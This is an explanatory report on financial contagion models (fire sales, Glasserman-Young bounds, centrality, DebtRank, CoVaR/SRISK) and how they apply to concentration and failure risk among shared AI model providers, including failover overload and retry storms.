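Two banks can also harm each other without any debt between them. If one has to sell assets quickly, in what economists call a fire sale, the price falls and the other loses money on its holdings of the same assets. Caccioli describes two models of fire sales, one that Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015) built and applied to European banks, and a later one by Cont and Schaanning.

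These models start from a table of what each bank holds. The numbers here are invented:

| Bank | Mortgage securities | Corporate bonds | Government bonds | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Each bank has assets of 100 and so a leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, of 10. Suppose that each wants to keep it there, and that every 9 of an asset that banks sell lowers its price by 1%. One round of forced selling then goes like this:

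1. Mortgage securities fall by 4%. P loses 2, which leaves it with assets of 98, capital of 8 and a leverage of more than 12.
2. To get back to a leverage of 10, P must cut its assets to 80. It sells 18 of corporate bonds and uses the money to repay debt.
3. The sale lowers the price of corporate bonds by 2%.
4. Q loses 1 on its corporate bonds, and P loses another 0.64 on the 32 it has left.

A loss of 2 has grown to 3.64, and Q has lost money although it held no mortgage securities and never lent to P. Q now has capital of 9 and assets of 99, so it must sell assets worth 9. If it sells government bonds, R also loses money, even though R and P hold no assets in common.

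P's selling causes Q's loss, so this is contagion and not a common-mode failure, even though no contract connects the two banks. A map of debts between banks would not show this link.

How banks behave matters much more in these models than in the models of default. If P had tolerated a leverage of 13, it would not have sold anything, and Q would have lost nothing. In Cont and Schaanning's model, banks likewise do nothing until their losses cross a threshold, and then sell to reduce their leverage. In work that Caccioli co-authored, banks that sold early to limit their own risk made the whole system less stable than banks that waited, and the harder they tried to hold their leverage steady, the less stable the system became.

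Cont and Schaanning also proposed measuring a bank's indirect exposure, the extra risk it faces because others hold the same assets. In the example, if P had to sell all 50 of its corporate bonds, their price would fall by about 5.6% and Q would lose about 2.8. To calculate this loss, Q would need to know what P holds and how easily the market can absorb a sale.

Something like this happened to hedge funds in August 2007. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) describes how some funds that traded by mathematical rules had to raise cash, perhaps because of mortgage losses, and sold American shares because those were quickest to sell. Many funds with similar strategies made large losses within days, and some closed. This could happen even if the funds owed each other nothing.

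### How much does contagion add?

All these models show how losses could spread, but that leaves open how much the spreading adds to the losses that banks would suffer anyway. Glasserman and Young (2013) compared the expected losses in a network of banks with those of the same banks after removing all the debts between them. They found an upper limit on the difference that needs no map of who owes whom:

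- A bank passes on only the part of a loss that exceeds its capital. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of such a loss, then, for the wide range of loss distributions that they consider, the amount it can expect to pass on is at most 1% of its expected loss.
- In their data on large European banks from 2011, no bank owed more than an estimated 43% of its debts to other banks. So at most 43% of any shortfall lands on banks, at most 43% of that lands on banks again, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.43 + 0.43² + …, or about 1.75 times the original shortfall.
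- Multiplying 1% by 1.75 gives 1.75%, the most that the network can add to expected losses.

This holds even if losses tend to hit many banks together. It also uses a broad measure of loss, which counts every unpaid debt as a further loss. The total loss in the A, B, C example is then 17: the original 8, the 6 that A failed to pay and the 3 that B failed to pay.

Even when Glasserman and Young added bankruptcy costs equal to half of every shortfall, the limit rose only to 4.2%. Bankruptcy costs can still matter in a particular case. In their example of a central bank with four smaller creditors, the loss needed to bring down the smaller banks falls from just over 80 to about 57 when these costs are included.

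The 1.75% limit applies to an average, but regulators worry mostly about rare disasters. A cascade that happened in one year out of a thousand could cause losses 17.5 times those of an average year without exceeding the limit. A separate result from Glasserman and Young is more reassuring about such disasters. Using average figures for the 50 largest European banks, they calculate that unpaid debts from one bank's failure cannot by themselves bring down a group of other banks whose combined capital is more than 3.2 times the failed bank's, however large its loss.

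Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model builds in a limit on contagion because it treats all creditors alike. In their own model, banks must pay depositors and other outsiders first, so losses fall first on other banks. Glasserman and Young reply that banks and outsiders often hold the same kinds of bank debt, so it is hard to rank creditors by who they are. German supervisors also told Upper that equal treatment was the more reasonable assumption in Germany. The objection is sound for any country where the law requires banks to be repaid last.

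The limit also changes with financial conditions. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?* (2019), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculated it for institutions with around 85% of American financial assets. The limit was small from 2002 to 2007, but by early 2009 contagion could have added up to 40% to the initial losses. By 2015 it had returned to its earlier level. The result is therefore reassuring in calm periods, when few banks are close to failing, but much less so in a crisis.

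Even the 40% is a ceiling, and the actual figure could have been close to zero. For the third quarter of 2008, the New York economists looked for the most and least dangerous patterns of debt that fit the same published totals. The least dangerous pattern produced spillovers about a tenth as large as the most dangerous one. The economists could not tell which was closer to the actual pattern without knowing who owed what to whom.

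Glasserman and Young argue that contagion can be serious, but only with an amplifier such as a fire sale or a loss of confidence, and events in 2008 mostly support them. The insurer AIG had guaranteed pools of mortgages and other assets. As those assets lost value, the banks that had bought the guarantees demanded more collateral, and these demands brought AIG down, in many cases before any payment on the guarantee was due. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that actual defaults caused only about a third of banks' losses from weak trading partners in 2007–2009. The rest came from marking down claims on partners that seemed more likely to default. Clearing and Furfine's method, as banks usually apply them, leave out these markdowns, so researchers built DebtRank and other models to include them.

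Channels can also do more damage together than separately. Caccioli reports that when researchers modeled debts between banks together with overlapping investments, using data on Mexican banks, they found that ignoring the interaction greatly underestimated the expected damage. Caccioli also judges that, across studies of banking systems, shared investments generally do more harm than loans between banks, and that debts between banks matter mainly because they make fire sales worse.

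Very little of this work has been tested against real bank failures. *Cross border interbank contagion in the european banking sector* found that a bank's place in the network helped explain whether it failed in a simulation, though less than its own financial ratios did. Huang and colleagues (2013) fitted a model of shared investments to the 2007 balance sheets of American commercial banks, and compared the banks that failed in the model with those that actually failed between 2008 and 2011. Caccioli judges that the model had "some explanatory power".

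## How can shared providers be ranked by the damage their failure would do?

A regulator that can watch only a few providers closely needs to know whose failure would do the most damage. Ranking providers by number of customers is easy but can put them in the wrong order. Suppose provider A supplies the model behind the note-taking tools of three hospitals, and provider B supplies a model to one payment clearer, a company that settles payments between banks. Both run their models on the same cloud host, which has no direct users.

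Each institution has a criticality score for the model it uses. The score is 0 if losing the model would make no difference and 1 if all essential work would stop. In this example, each hospital scores 0.1, because doctors can still type their notes, and the clearer scores 0.9. A provider's impact is the sum of the scores of every institution that would lose service if the provider failed. This gives 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. The host has the largest impact, 1.2, because its failure would stop both A and B.

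### Scores based on position in the network

Centrality scores how important a node is by its position in a network. The simplest kind, degree, counts a node's links. If only links to users count, A comes first with three, B has one, and the host comes last with none.

Eigenvector centrality makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so links with important nodes count for more. The measure fails if the links run only from supplier to user. A hospital supplies nobody, so its score would be zero. A's score depends on the hospitals' scores, so it would also be zero, and so would the host's.

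If an analyst ignores the direction of the links and sets A's score at 1, the host gets 0.67, each hospital 0.48 and B 0.41. Each hospital outranks B, the provider behind the payment clearer, just because it is linked directly to A. *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex* (2018) finds that eigenvector centrality can be unreliable in networks that would split into disconnected parts without one node, as this one would without the host, and that Katz centrality is more robust.

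Katz centrality counts the routes that lead from a node to others. Bartolucci, Caravelli and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution of centrality measures on undirected random networks via cavity method*, define it as a sum in which longer routes count for less:

K = α × (one-step routes) + α² × (two-step routes) + α³ × (three-step routes) + …

The host has two one-step routes, to A and B, and four two-step routes, to the users. Its score is therefore 2α + 4α², while A's is 3α and B's is α. The analyst has to choose α, and the choice decides who comes first:

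| Measure | Provider A | Provider B | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct users | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Eigenvector centrality, ignoring direction | 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Katz centrality, α = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Katz centrality, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Impact | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The host ranks above A once α exceeds 0.25. Benzi and Klymko (2013) prove a more general result in *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*. Katz centrality ranks nodes as degree does when α is close to zero, and as eigenvector centrality does when α is close to the highest value for which the sum stays finite.

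No value of α puts B ahead of A, because the formula gives a hospital's notes and a clearer's payments equal weight. Benzi and Klymko mention that analysts can give the nodes different weights. If the weights are the criticality scores, with zero for the providers, and α is 1, the result equals the impact in the last row. The difficult part is therefore finding the right weights, which a map of the network doesn't contain.

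Another problem with Katz centrality is that it counts an institution twice if it can be reached by two routes. A hospital that used A for notes and B for billing would count twice in the host's score, even if the failure of one had already stopped all its essential work. *Centrality measures in networks based on nodes attributes* (2016) adds that a node can get a high Katz score just by being next to a well-connected one.

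### Concentration

The Herfindahl index measures how much a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of every company's market share, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten companies with equal shares. Its reciprocal is the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same index.

In the example, A has three quarters of the users and B has one quarter, so the index is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, equivalent to 1.6 equal providers. If shares are measured by total impact instead, A has one quarter and B has three quarters, so the index is still 0.625. The index shows that the market is concentrated, but not which provider to watch. It also depends on the layer being measured, and for cloud hosting it is 1.

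Shelby argues that a few firms supply foundation models and that the infrastructure behind them is even more concentrated. The best available map of the industry, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), weakly supports this. It used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 news reports, press releases and other public documents. The concentration index was 0.036 for relationships involving AI models, equivalent to about 28 companies of equal size, and 0.054 for chips and computing, equivalent to about 18.

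These shares are based on the number of recorded relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a contract that a whole bank depends on. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would be more concentrated.

They also conclude that concentration is rising, because the most connected tenth of organisations hold a growing share of the relationships. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which suggests that concentration is falling. Both could happen if many small companies were joining at the edge of the network, so it is unclear whether dependence on the largest providers has grown.

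### DebtRank

Poledna, Rovenskaya and colleagues point out that centrality scores can't be clearly interpreted as losses, and they recommend DebtRank instead. In *DebtRank*, Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012) designed the measure to estimate how much of a financial network's value is affected when one or more banks get into trouble.

DebtRank includes the markdowns that lenders make before any default, which the clearing model and Furfine's method leave out. A bank that has lost half its capital is more likely to default later, so a loan to it is already worth less.

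DebtRank gives each bank a level of distress, h, which is the share of its capital that it has lost. Distress spreads from borrowers to lenders in steps:

hᵢ(t+1) = min( 1 , hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ(t) )

Here wᵢⱼ is the share of bank i's capital that would be lost if bank j repaid nothing, capped at 1. The sum includes only banks that first became distressed in step t, so each bank passes on distress only once. Battiston and colleagues added this restriction because distress could otherwise go round a loop of loans forever, and the model would count the same damage repeatedly.

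Suppose banks X and Y each have capital of 10 and have lent each other 5, so w is 0.5 in both directions. X then loses 2 on an outside investment:

1. X has lost 20% of its capital, so its distress is 0.2.
2. Y's distress rises by half of that, to 0.1, which is a loss of 1.
3. X's distress rises by half of Y's, to 0.25, which is a further loss of 0.5. X has already had its turn, so the process ends.

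The total loss is 3.5, although neither bank is close to failing. The clearing model and Furfine's method would both put it at 2.

The final score is the sum of each bank's distress, weighted by its share of the network's economic value, minus the same sum at the start. If X and Y are equally valuable, the DebtRank of X's loss is 0.175 − 0.1 = 0.075, so contagion affected 7.5% of the network's value. Multiplying this share by the network's total value gives an amount of money, which is impossible with a Katz score.

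Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes during the financial crisis. At the start of the crisis, one institution's failure would have affected 8% of the group's value on average, rising to 52% at the peak. By then, many could each have affected more than 70%, though none held more than about a tenth of the assets. The Herfindahl index of the Federal Reserve's loans, which measures their concentration, stayed near 0.05 throughout, so a regulator watching only that index would have seen little change.

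However, the increase is partly a result of the method. Loans between the institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the institutions' shareholdings in one another instead, and assumed that each link became more dangerous as share prices fell. They also report that DebtRank, unlike three other measures, responded long before the peak. This result is encouraging, but it comes from looking back at a single crisis.

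The finding that size is a poor guide to impact has more support. The correlation between an institution's assets and its DebtRank was always below 0.4. A later study of 796 Austrian banks and 49,363 other firms, described by Poledna and colleagues, found that some firms with assets under €1 billion were systemically important.

### Passing on distress more than once

In the example with X and Y, the process ends too early. X loses another 0.5 in the last step, which makes Y's loan to X worth less again, but X can no longer pass this on. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in a second paper called *DebtRank*, fixed this by letting a bank keep passing on distress until it fails, but only the new distress from the latest step:

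hᵢ(t+1) = min( 1 , hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [ hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1) ] )

Λᵢⱼ is the amount that bank i lent to bank j divided by bank i's capital, no longer capped at 1. Only new distress spreads, so the model doesn't count old losses again. X and Y pass ever smaller losses back and forth, and the total settles at 4 instead of 3.5.

The original rule's error can be much larger than this. A bank that lost 1% of its capital at first and 60% later would pass on only the 1%. Bardoscia and colleagues prove that the original rule never gives larger losses than the repaired version. For 183 European banks, they found that the repaired version gave losses 1.3 times as large in 2008 and 1.7 times as large in 2013, though they had to estimate who had lent to whom. Some later accounts, such as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), attribute a repaired rule to the 2012 paper, so two published DebtRank scores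 may not be comparable.

The repaired rule also provides a test of whether the whole system amplifies losses. The largest eigenvalue of the table of Λ values is roughly the factor by which new distress is multiplied in each step. For X and Y it is 0.5, so losses die out. If each had lent the other 12, it would be 1.2, and even a small loss would grow until at least one of them failed.

Both versions can greatly exaggerate the damage because they assume that a lender marks down a loan by the same percentage as the borrower's loss of capital. In the earlier example of a chain of debts, A owed B 10, B owed C 10, and the three banks had capital of 2, 3 and 15. If A loses 0.2, a tenth of its capital, then under the repaired rule B marks its loan down by 1, a third of its own capital, and C marks its loan down by 3.3. The losses total 4.5, even though A can still repay everything. Caccioli describes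 a later version in which a borrower's small losses have little effect on its lenders, which seems more realistic.

### Applying DebtRank to providers and users

DebtRank can also be applied to the network of AI providers and users. The analyst sets the failed provider's distress to 1, uses criticality in place of w, and counts only the distress of users. Links from the host to the providers have a strength of 1 because neither provider can run without it. With each user weighted equally, the sums are again 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.2 for the host. The original and repaired rules agree here because there is only one route from the host to each user. They could differ if a hospital lost its note-taking tool and the clearer's trouble later delayed its payments. The original rule would pass only the first setback on to a neighbouring hospital, while the repaired rule would pass on both.

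Researchers have ranked members of other two-sided networks in a similar way. *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* links financial institutions to the government debt they held during the eurozone crisis of 2010–2012. The largest holders usually mattered most, but smaller ones also became important when the system was unstable.

### Measures that use market prices

Poledna and colleagues describe several other measures of systemic risk that don't require a map of the network, including CoVaR and SRISK. CoVaR starts from value at risk, a loss that the financial system should exceed only rarely, such as one day in twenty. It compares the system's value at risk when a particular bank is in distress with its value at risk when that bank is in its normal state. SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis, based on its size, its debts and how far its shares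 tend to fall when the whole market falls.

Researchers usually estimate both from share prices, which public hospitals and many AI providers don't have. A cloud host may belong to a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, whose share price also reflects its other businesses. Even a perfect share price would reflect investors' losses rather than harm to patients.

Market prices can also understate risk. In Poledna and colleagues' data for Mexico, market indicators soon returned to their levels before the financial crisis, but expected losses calculated from the banking network were still about four times higher in 2013 than before the crisis. They conclude that the market underestimated the risk, but the comparison alone can't rule out that the network model overestimated it.

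### What can break a ranking

The ranking of real AI companies depends on the measure used. In the map by Cen and colleagues, Google has the most links, Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps, and OpenAI comes first on PageRank, a relative of eigenvector centrality. When only supply relationships are counted, Amazon has fewer than half as many links as Google (198 against 426) but reaches almost as many organisations within two steps (1,018 against 1,019). A count of direct links can therefore understate Amazon's importance, as it can for the cloud host in the example.

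Missing links can change the order completely. If an analyst doesn't know that B runs on the host, the host's calculated impact falls from 1.2 to 0.3, level with A. If the analyst doesn't know about either provider's link to the host, it falls to zero. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of their recorded relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. Four were impossible to check, and one was partly wrong. This check supports the links they found but gives little information about the ones they missed. Public documents leave out private deals, and because the search began from 36 model developers, it covers hospitals and utilities less well. Researchers can estimate some missing links from totals, but the ranking then depends on how accurate those estimates are.

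Past incidents are not a reliable substitute for a map. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that the worst danger lies with shared providers even if most recorded incidents happen elsewhere. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the example, where the host's failure could do the most damage even if it had never failed before.

Wrong criticality scores are harder to notice. If the hospitals' true score is above 0.3 instead of 0.1, perhaps because they no longer have enough staff to write notes by hand, A overtakes B. Adding up the scores also involves a value judgement, because it treats nine hospitals with slow paperwork as equal to one clearer that can barely settle payments. DebtRank avoids this judgement among banks by measuring every loss in money, but harm to hospitals and payment systems has no obvious common unit. Official scores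 for systemically important banks depend on similar judgements, since they combine unlike things such as size and substitutability.

The ranking can also change during an outage, as institutions find substitutes. Suppose the clearer can switch to another provider after four hours, while the hospitals need 48. If damage is criticality multiplied by time, B's failure does 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units of damage and A's does 0.3 × 48 = 14.4. B's failure has done more total damage for the first 12 hours, and A's has done more after that. Damage may not build up so evenly, since a clearer that is down at the end of the day could do much more damage than one that is down in the morning. A useful ranking would therefore state the outage length it assumes.

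Substitutes can also fail together. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) models 86,385 firms in Ecuador, using tax records of who sold to whom. In the model, a failed supplier is easy to replace if it was small compared with what is still working in its industry. A supplier with 10% of the market is easy to replace while its rivals are running, but impossible to replace if rivals with another 80% have also stopped, because the remaining 10% already has its own customers.

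If the most extreme pair of firms failed together, they would stop 94% of the network's production, about 257 times the sum of the damage from their separate failures. That sum is less than 0.4%, so a regulator watching only the 64 firms that could each stop more than 80% alone would have missed both. Such pairs are rare. Only 0.14% of two million randomly chosen pairs caused more than four times the sum of their separate damage. The model has no timing, and Fialkowski and colleagues say that the largest cascades might take months, so firms could adjust and the real damage could be smaller. DebtRank cannot produce this amplification, because it has no substitution and the damage from two failures never exceeds the sum of the damage from each.

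The same thing can happen with AI providers. Suppose the payment clearer arranges to switch to A immediately if B fails. B's impact then falls from 0.9 to almost nothing, and A's stays at 0.3. The host's impact is still 1.2, because A and B both run on it.

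## Where does the comparison with banks hold, and where does it break down?

Institutions that share an AI model mostly fail together from a common cause rather than by passing failures to one another. If an endpoint goes down, a hospital and a bank that both call it lose service at the same moment, and keeping one running would not have protected the other. Banks can also fail together, for example because they all hold mortgages when house prices fall. Research on such common losses applies to AI users much better than research on debts between banks does. The one kind of true contagion in AI services is between providers, and it can happen when customers of a failed provider move to its rivals and overload them.

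### Why more users do not dilute a shared fault

Suppose each of n users fails on a given day with probability p. Let ρ be the average correlation between the failures of two users, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. On average a share p of the users fails each day, whatever ρ is. The variance of that share is

p(1 − p) [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ]

The formula adds the variance of each user's own failures, p(1 − p), weighted by 1/n, to the covariance between pairs of users, ρp(1 − p), weighted by (n − 1)/n. As n grows, users' separate failures average out and the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but the variance cannot fall below ρp(1 − p). Investors face the same limit, because buying shares in more companies protects them against one company's bad luck but not against a fall in the whole market.

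Suppose 100 users each lose their model on 1% of days. The average is one failure a day in every case, but the standard deviation, which measures how far a day typically departs from the average, varies tenfold:

| Arrangement | ρ for 100 users | Standard deviation of the failing share, 100 users | The same, 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user fails independently | 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Five independent providers with equal numbers of users | 0.19 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
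| One provider for everybody | 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

If the 100 users fail independently, ten or more fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If they share one provider, all 100 fail together on three or four days a year. With five providers serving 20 users each, at least one group of 20 fails on about 18 days a year, but all 100 almost never fail at once.

When providers fail independently and each takes all its users down with it, the expression in square brackets equals the Herfindahl index of the providers' shares of users, which is 0.2 for five equal providers. Here the index measures exactly how much the failing share will vary, although it is a poor guide to which provider a regulator should watch. The equality does not hold if the providers share a cloud host, because their failures are then correlated. It also applies only to outages. For wrong answers, ρ depends on how often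 different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have begun to measure.

The formula's ρ cannot be used to distinguish common-mode failure from contagion, because both make institutions fail on the same days. They differ in how much protecting one institution helps the others. If 100 hospitals share an endpoint and one installs a working backup, the other 99 still lose the model when the endpoint fails. If failures spread from hospital to hospital, one well-placed backup might protect many of them. A regulator who mistook common-mode failure for contagion could therefore spend a lot of money protecting a few central hospitals and do very little for the rest.

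### Common losses and contagion among Austrian banks

Banks face both common losses and contagion, so researchers can compare the two. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006), in *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, used data on all Austrian banks to do this. They simulated losses on the banks' investments and customer loans, then identified which banks failed from these losses alone and which failed because a failed bank had not repaid them. Banks' similar investments were the main source of risk to the system. Contagion was rare, but it could wipe out a major part of the banking system.

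How rare contagion was depends on how much a failed bank's creditors get back. Elsinger and colleagues found contagion in 0.045% of their three-month scenarios if creditors shared everything the failed bank had left. If failed banks paid other banks nothing, the figure was 0.863%, about 19 times as high. Under that harsher assumption, contagion also accounts for nearly all of a typical bank's default risk. The median chance of default was 0.54% a quarter, and so was the median chance of default caused by other banks' failure to pay.

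The two dangers are connected because common losses make contagion much more likely. In one variant, Elsinger and colleagues paired the largest losses on investments with the largest losses on loans, and assumed that failed banks paid other banks nothing. Contagion followed in about 0.1% of scenarios where at most five banks failed from their own losses, in 53% of those where 11 to 20 did, and in all of those where more than 50 did.

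The Austrian results make it plausible that hospitals would be more likely to cause each other to fail if a shared endpoint had already slowed them all. But we can't infer from these results how often this would happen or how many hospitals would have to slow down first.

### From banks to fleets of AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the common-factor argument to fleets of AI agents. Both work at the Federal Reserve but don't write on its behalf. In their model, part of each agent's harm comes from a fault in the shared foundation model, which either happens or doesn't, and the rest comes from the agent's own mistakes.

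They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst few percent of cases. Suppose the shared model has a fault on 1% of days, which causes 100 units of harm to each agent, and each agent's own mistakes cause 1 unit a day on average. The average harm per agent is then 2 units a day. In a very large fleet, the harm from the agents' own mistakes averages almost exactly 1 unit per agent every day. The worst 5% of days include all the days with a fault, so the average harm per agent over them is 100 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 + 1 = 21 units. Adding agents does not reduce this figure, but without the shared fault it would fall towards 1 as the fleet grew.

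The proof makes several assumptions:

- The shared fault has a fixed size and harms the agents by a fixed amount on average.
- The agents' own mistakes are independent of the fault and of each other, and follow the same distribution with a finite variance.
- The fault is rarer than the tail being measured. In the example, it happens on 1% of days and the tail is 5%.

The weak point is that Nagaraj and Lee assume the shared fault rather than derive it. If a fault happened once in 10,000 days, or caused each agent very little loss, the floor would still exist but would hardly matter. They warn that they did not fit any of their illustrative numbers to a real deployment or market.

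The same caution applies to their simulation of 256 agents. A single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. With 256 agents, the reserve per agent falls to $153 if they fail independently, but only to $782 if they share a model. The gap shows how much a common factor can matter, but its size depends on the chosen parameters.

Nagaraj and Lee also model contagion between linked agents. A compromised agent has some probability of compromising each agent it is linked to. If each agent has four links on average and the probability is 20%, each compromise leads to about 0.8 more, and the outbreak dies out. At 50%, each leads to about two more, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. This part of the theory doesn't apply to a hospital and a bank that only call the same endpoint, because they have no such link. It would apply if their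 agents read each other's messages or used each other as tools.

Agents can also influence each other even when none has been compromised. If each agent's harm rises by half of the average harm among its peers, the risk from a shared fault doubles. Without a shared fault, this influence raises the average harm in a very large fleet but adds no further risk of a very bad day. However, if agents defer to each other more under stress, they begin to err together, and giving every institution its own model would not remove that risk.

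### A model as a shared asset

The comparison with banks holds best for models of overlapping portfolios, which link banks to the assets they hold. An analyst can link hospitals and banks to the AI models they use in the same way. A fault in an AI model then corresponds to a fall in an asset's price. The fault harms each institution in proportion to how much it relies on that AI model, even if the institutions have no dealings with each other.

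Fire sales have no close counterpart, however, because a hospital that stops using a faulty model does not make the model worse for a bank. If the model is failing because it is overloaded, the bank even benefits when the hospital stops using it.

This difference could make a standard test misleading. Caccioli describes a table that gives, for each pair of banks, the probability that one's failure would bring down the other through their shared investments. As with DebtRank, trouble can keep growing if the table's largest eigenvalue is above one. For institutions that share only an AI model, every entry would be close to zero, and so would the eigenvalue. An analyst using this test would call the system safe even if a single fault in the model could stop every institution.

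The analyst can avoid this mistake by adding the foundation model to the map and assuming that it fails, as bank researchers assume that an asset loses value. Rankings of providers by impact also start by assuming that a provider fails.

### Where the banking assumptions fail

When one bank cannot pay another, the loss is a definite sum of money. In the clearing example with banks A, B and C, a loss of 8 was still 8 after it had passed through all three. If a bank has more creditors, each bears less of the loss. An AI outage, by contrast, harms each user separately, so a second hospital on the same endpoint roughly doubles the total harm instead of taking on half of the first hospital's.

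Some of the most reassuring results about banks therefore don't apply to shared foundation models. Links between banks can make a system safer against small shocks because they spread the loss, but connecting more users to one AI provider doesn't spread losses in this way. Glasserman and Young's low upper bound on contagion also depends on a bank passing on only the losses that exceed its capital, whereas a wrong answer can be passed on in full. If a hospital's AI tool records the wrong dose and sends the record to a pharmacy and a clinic, both receive the whole error.

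AI users also lack anything that works quite like capital. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons:

- Capital and losses are both in money, but an agent might leak patient records and also make a wrong payment, and no agreed rate converts one harm into the other.
- A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. Safeguards on AI are more specialised, so a hospital can't use staff who check the model's answers to recover leaked data.
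- Capital can make up for a loss afterwards. Once somebody has stolen data or sent a payment that nobody can recall, no reserve can reverse it.

Elsinger and colleagues found that a lender of last resort, such as a central bank, would need surprisingly little money to prevent contagion in Austria. Money can reach any bank quickly, but an emergency loan would not restart a failed model. The nearest equivalent for an outage is slack, such as enough hospital staff to type notes by hand for a day, and slack at one hospital is hard to move to another. A government could pay for spare computing capacity in advance, but that would not help if the model itself was giving wrong answers.

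Time also matters more for AI users. In the basic banking models, a failed bank stays failed, and the calculation does not include time. An AI outage ends, and the harm depends on how long it lasts. Suppose three institutions can manage without their AI model for one hour, eight hours and 48 hours respectively. A four-hour outage would bring down one of them and a 12-hour outage would bring down two, but a cascade model that leaves out time would represent both outages as the same event.

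Recovery-time estimates based on ordinary cloud services may not be reliable for AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that the time engineers took to contain a problem differed significantly between language-model services and other cloud services. Infrastructure was the main cause of the language-model incidents.

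An AI failure may also go unnoticed. Banks can hide losses for years, but a creditor notices when a payment due doesn't arrive. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an AI fault with no such signal. Pandey and Singh were testing a gateway, software that directs each request from an application to one of several model providers. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added its own part and saved the result, so the second save erased what the first had added. The model then answered without part of the conversation, and the system reported every request as successful. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were measuring whether the model stayed in character during long conversations.

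They conclude that the worst failures of this kind of software are silent. Their catalogue contains only five failures, two of them silent, and both authors work for a company in the gateway business. This is good evidence that silent failures happen, but not of how common or harmful they are. Silent failures are still a problem for DebtRank, in which lenders mark down their claims on a troubled bank. An institution that doesn't know its model is faulty marks down nothing and keeps acting on the model's answers.

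In the common-factor formula, p is also a fixed number that past failures can help to estimate. This is reasonable for a bad update but much less so for an attack, because attackers choose when and where to strike and adapt to defences. A year without a successful attack may therefore be weak evidence about the next one. Nagaraj and Lee add that a widely shared model is an attractive target. If the attacker's reward grows with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same, each new user makes an attack more worthwhile. Then p rises as the system grows, and so does the floor ρp(1 − p). This argument depends on the cost staying constant, but a provider with more customers may also spend more on security.

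The greatest difference may be who gets hurt. Bank failures harm people too, through lost jobs and savings, but models of bank failures measure financial losses, and creditors can often be repaid later. No payment can undo a patient's overdose, and a model of financial losses could show a hospital as sound while its patients were being harmed.

### Overload after failover

Depositors who leave a failing bank usually strengthen its rivals by bringing them money, unless the panic spreads. When an AI provider fails and its customers switch to a backup, which is called failover, they bring the rivals more work. If so many customers switch at once that a rival runs out of spare computing capacity, it can fail too.

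Suppose three providers each receive 30 requests a second and can handle 40. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other two receive 45 each and are overloaded. They could cope if no more than two-thirds of the failed provider's requests moved to them. With five such providers, the remaining four would receive 37.5 each and could handle all the extra requests. A second failure would overload the last three, which would then receive 50 each.

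Retries can make the overload worse. When a program gets no answer in time, it usually sends the request again, so the busiest servers receive even more work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a system that nominally handles 300 requests a second. It could manage ordinary demand of 280, but if each request is sent twice, the load is 560. The system can then stay overloaded after the original surge has passed.

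Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning that the effect persists after the trigger has ended. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) simulates a server that normally receives 30 requests per time step and can process 35. The server recovers quickly from a small enough surge, but in a retry storm, long delays cause retries that keep the delays long. According to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), such failures are rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites an earlier study that found at least four among 15 major AWS outages in a decade.

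Pandey and Singh observed a retry storm in a test of 100 AI agents. After a provider returned a brief error, all the agents waited for the same fixed time and tried again together. They used up the provider's request limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Slightly different, random wait times would have spread out the retries.

The evidence that overload spreads from one AI provider to another is much weaker. On 14 July 2026, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and some users had errors for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). The incident confirms that misplaced traffic can overwhelm part of a large service, but it happened inside one company, and OpenAI ended it by reversing the change.

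Reports on rival services are harder to interpret. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes a day when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down, and attributes Perplexity's trouble to a surge in requests. This fits the idea that ChatGPT's users had switched to Perplexity, but the report doesn't trace the requests to their source. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports a surge in searches for alternatives during another ChatGPT outage, which lasted more than ten hours, but searches alone don't show that users overloaded another service.

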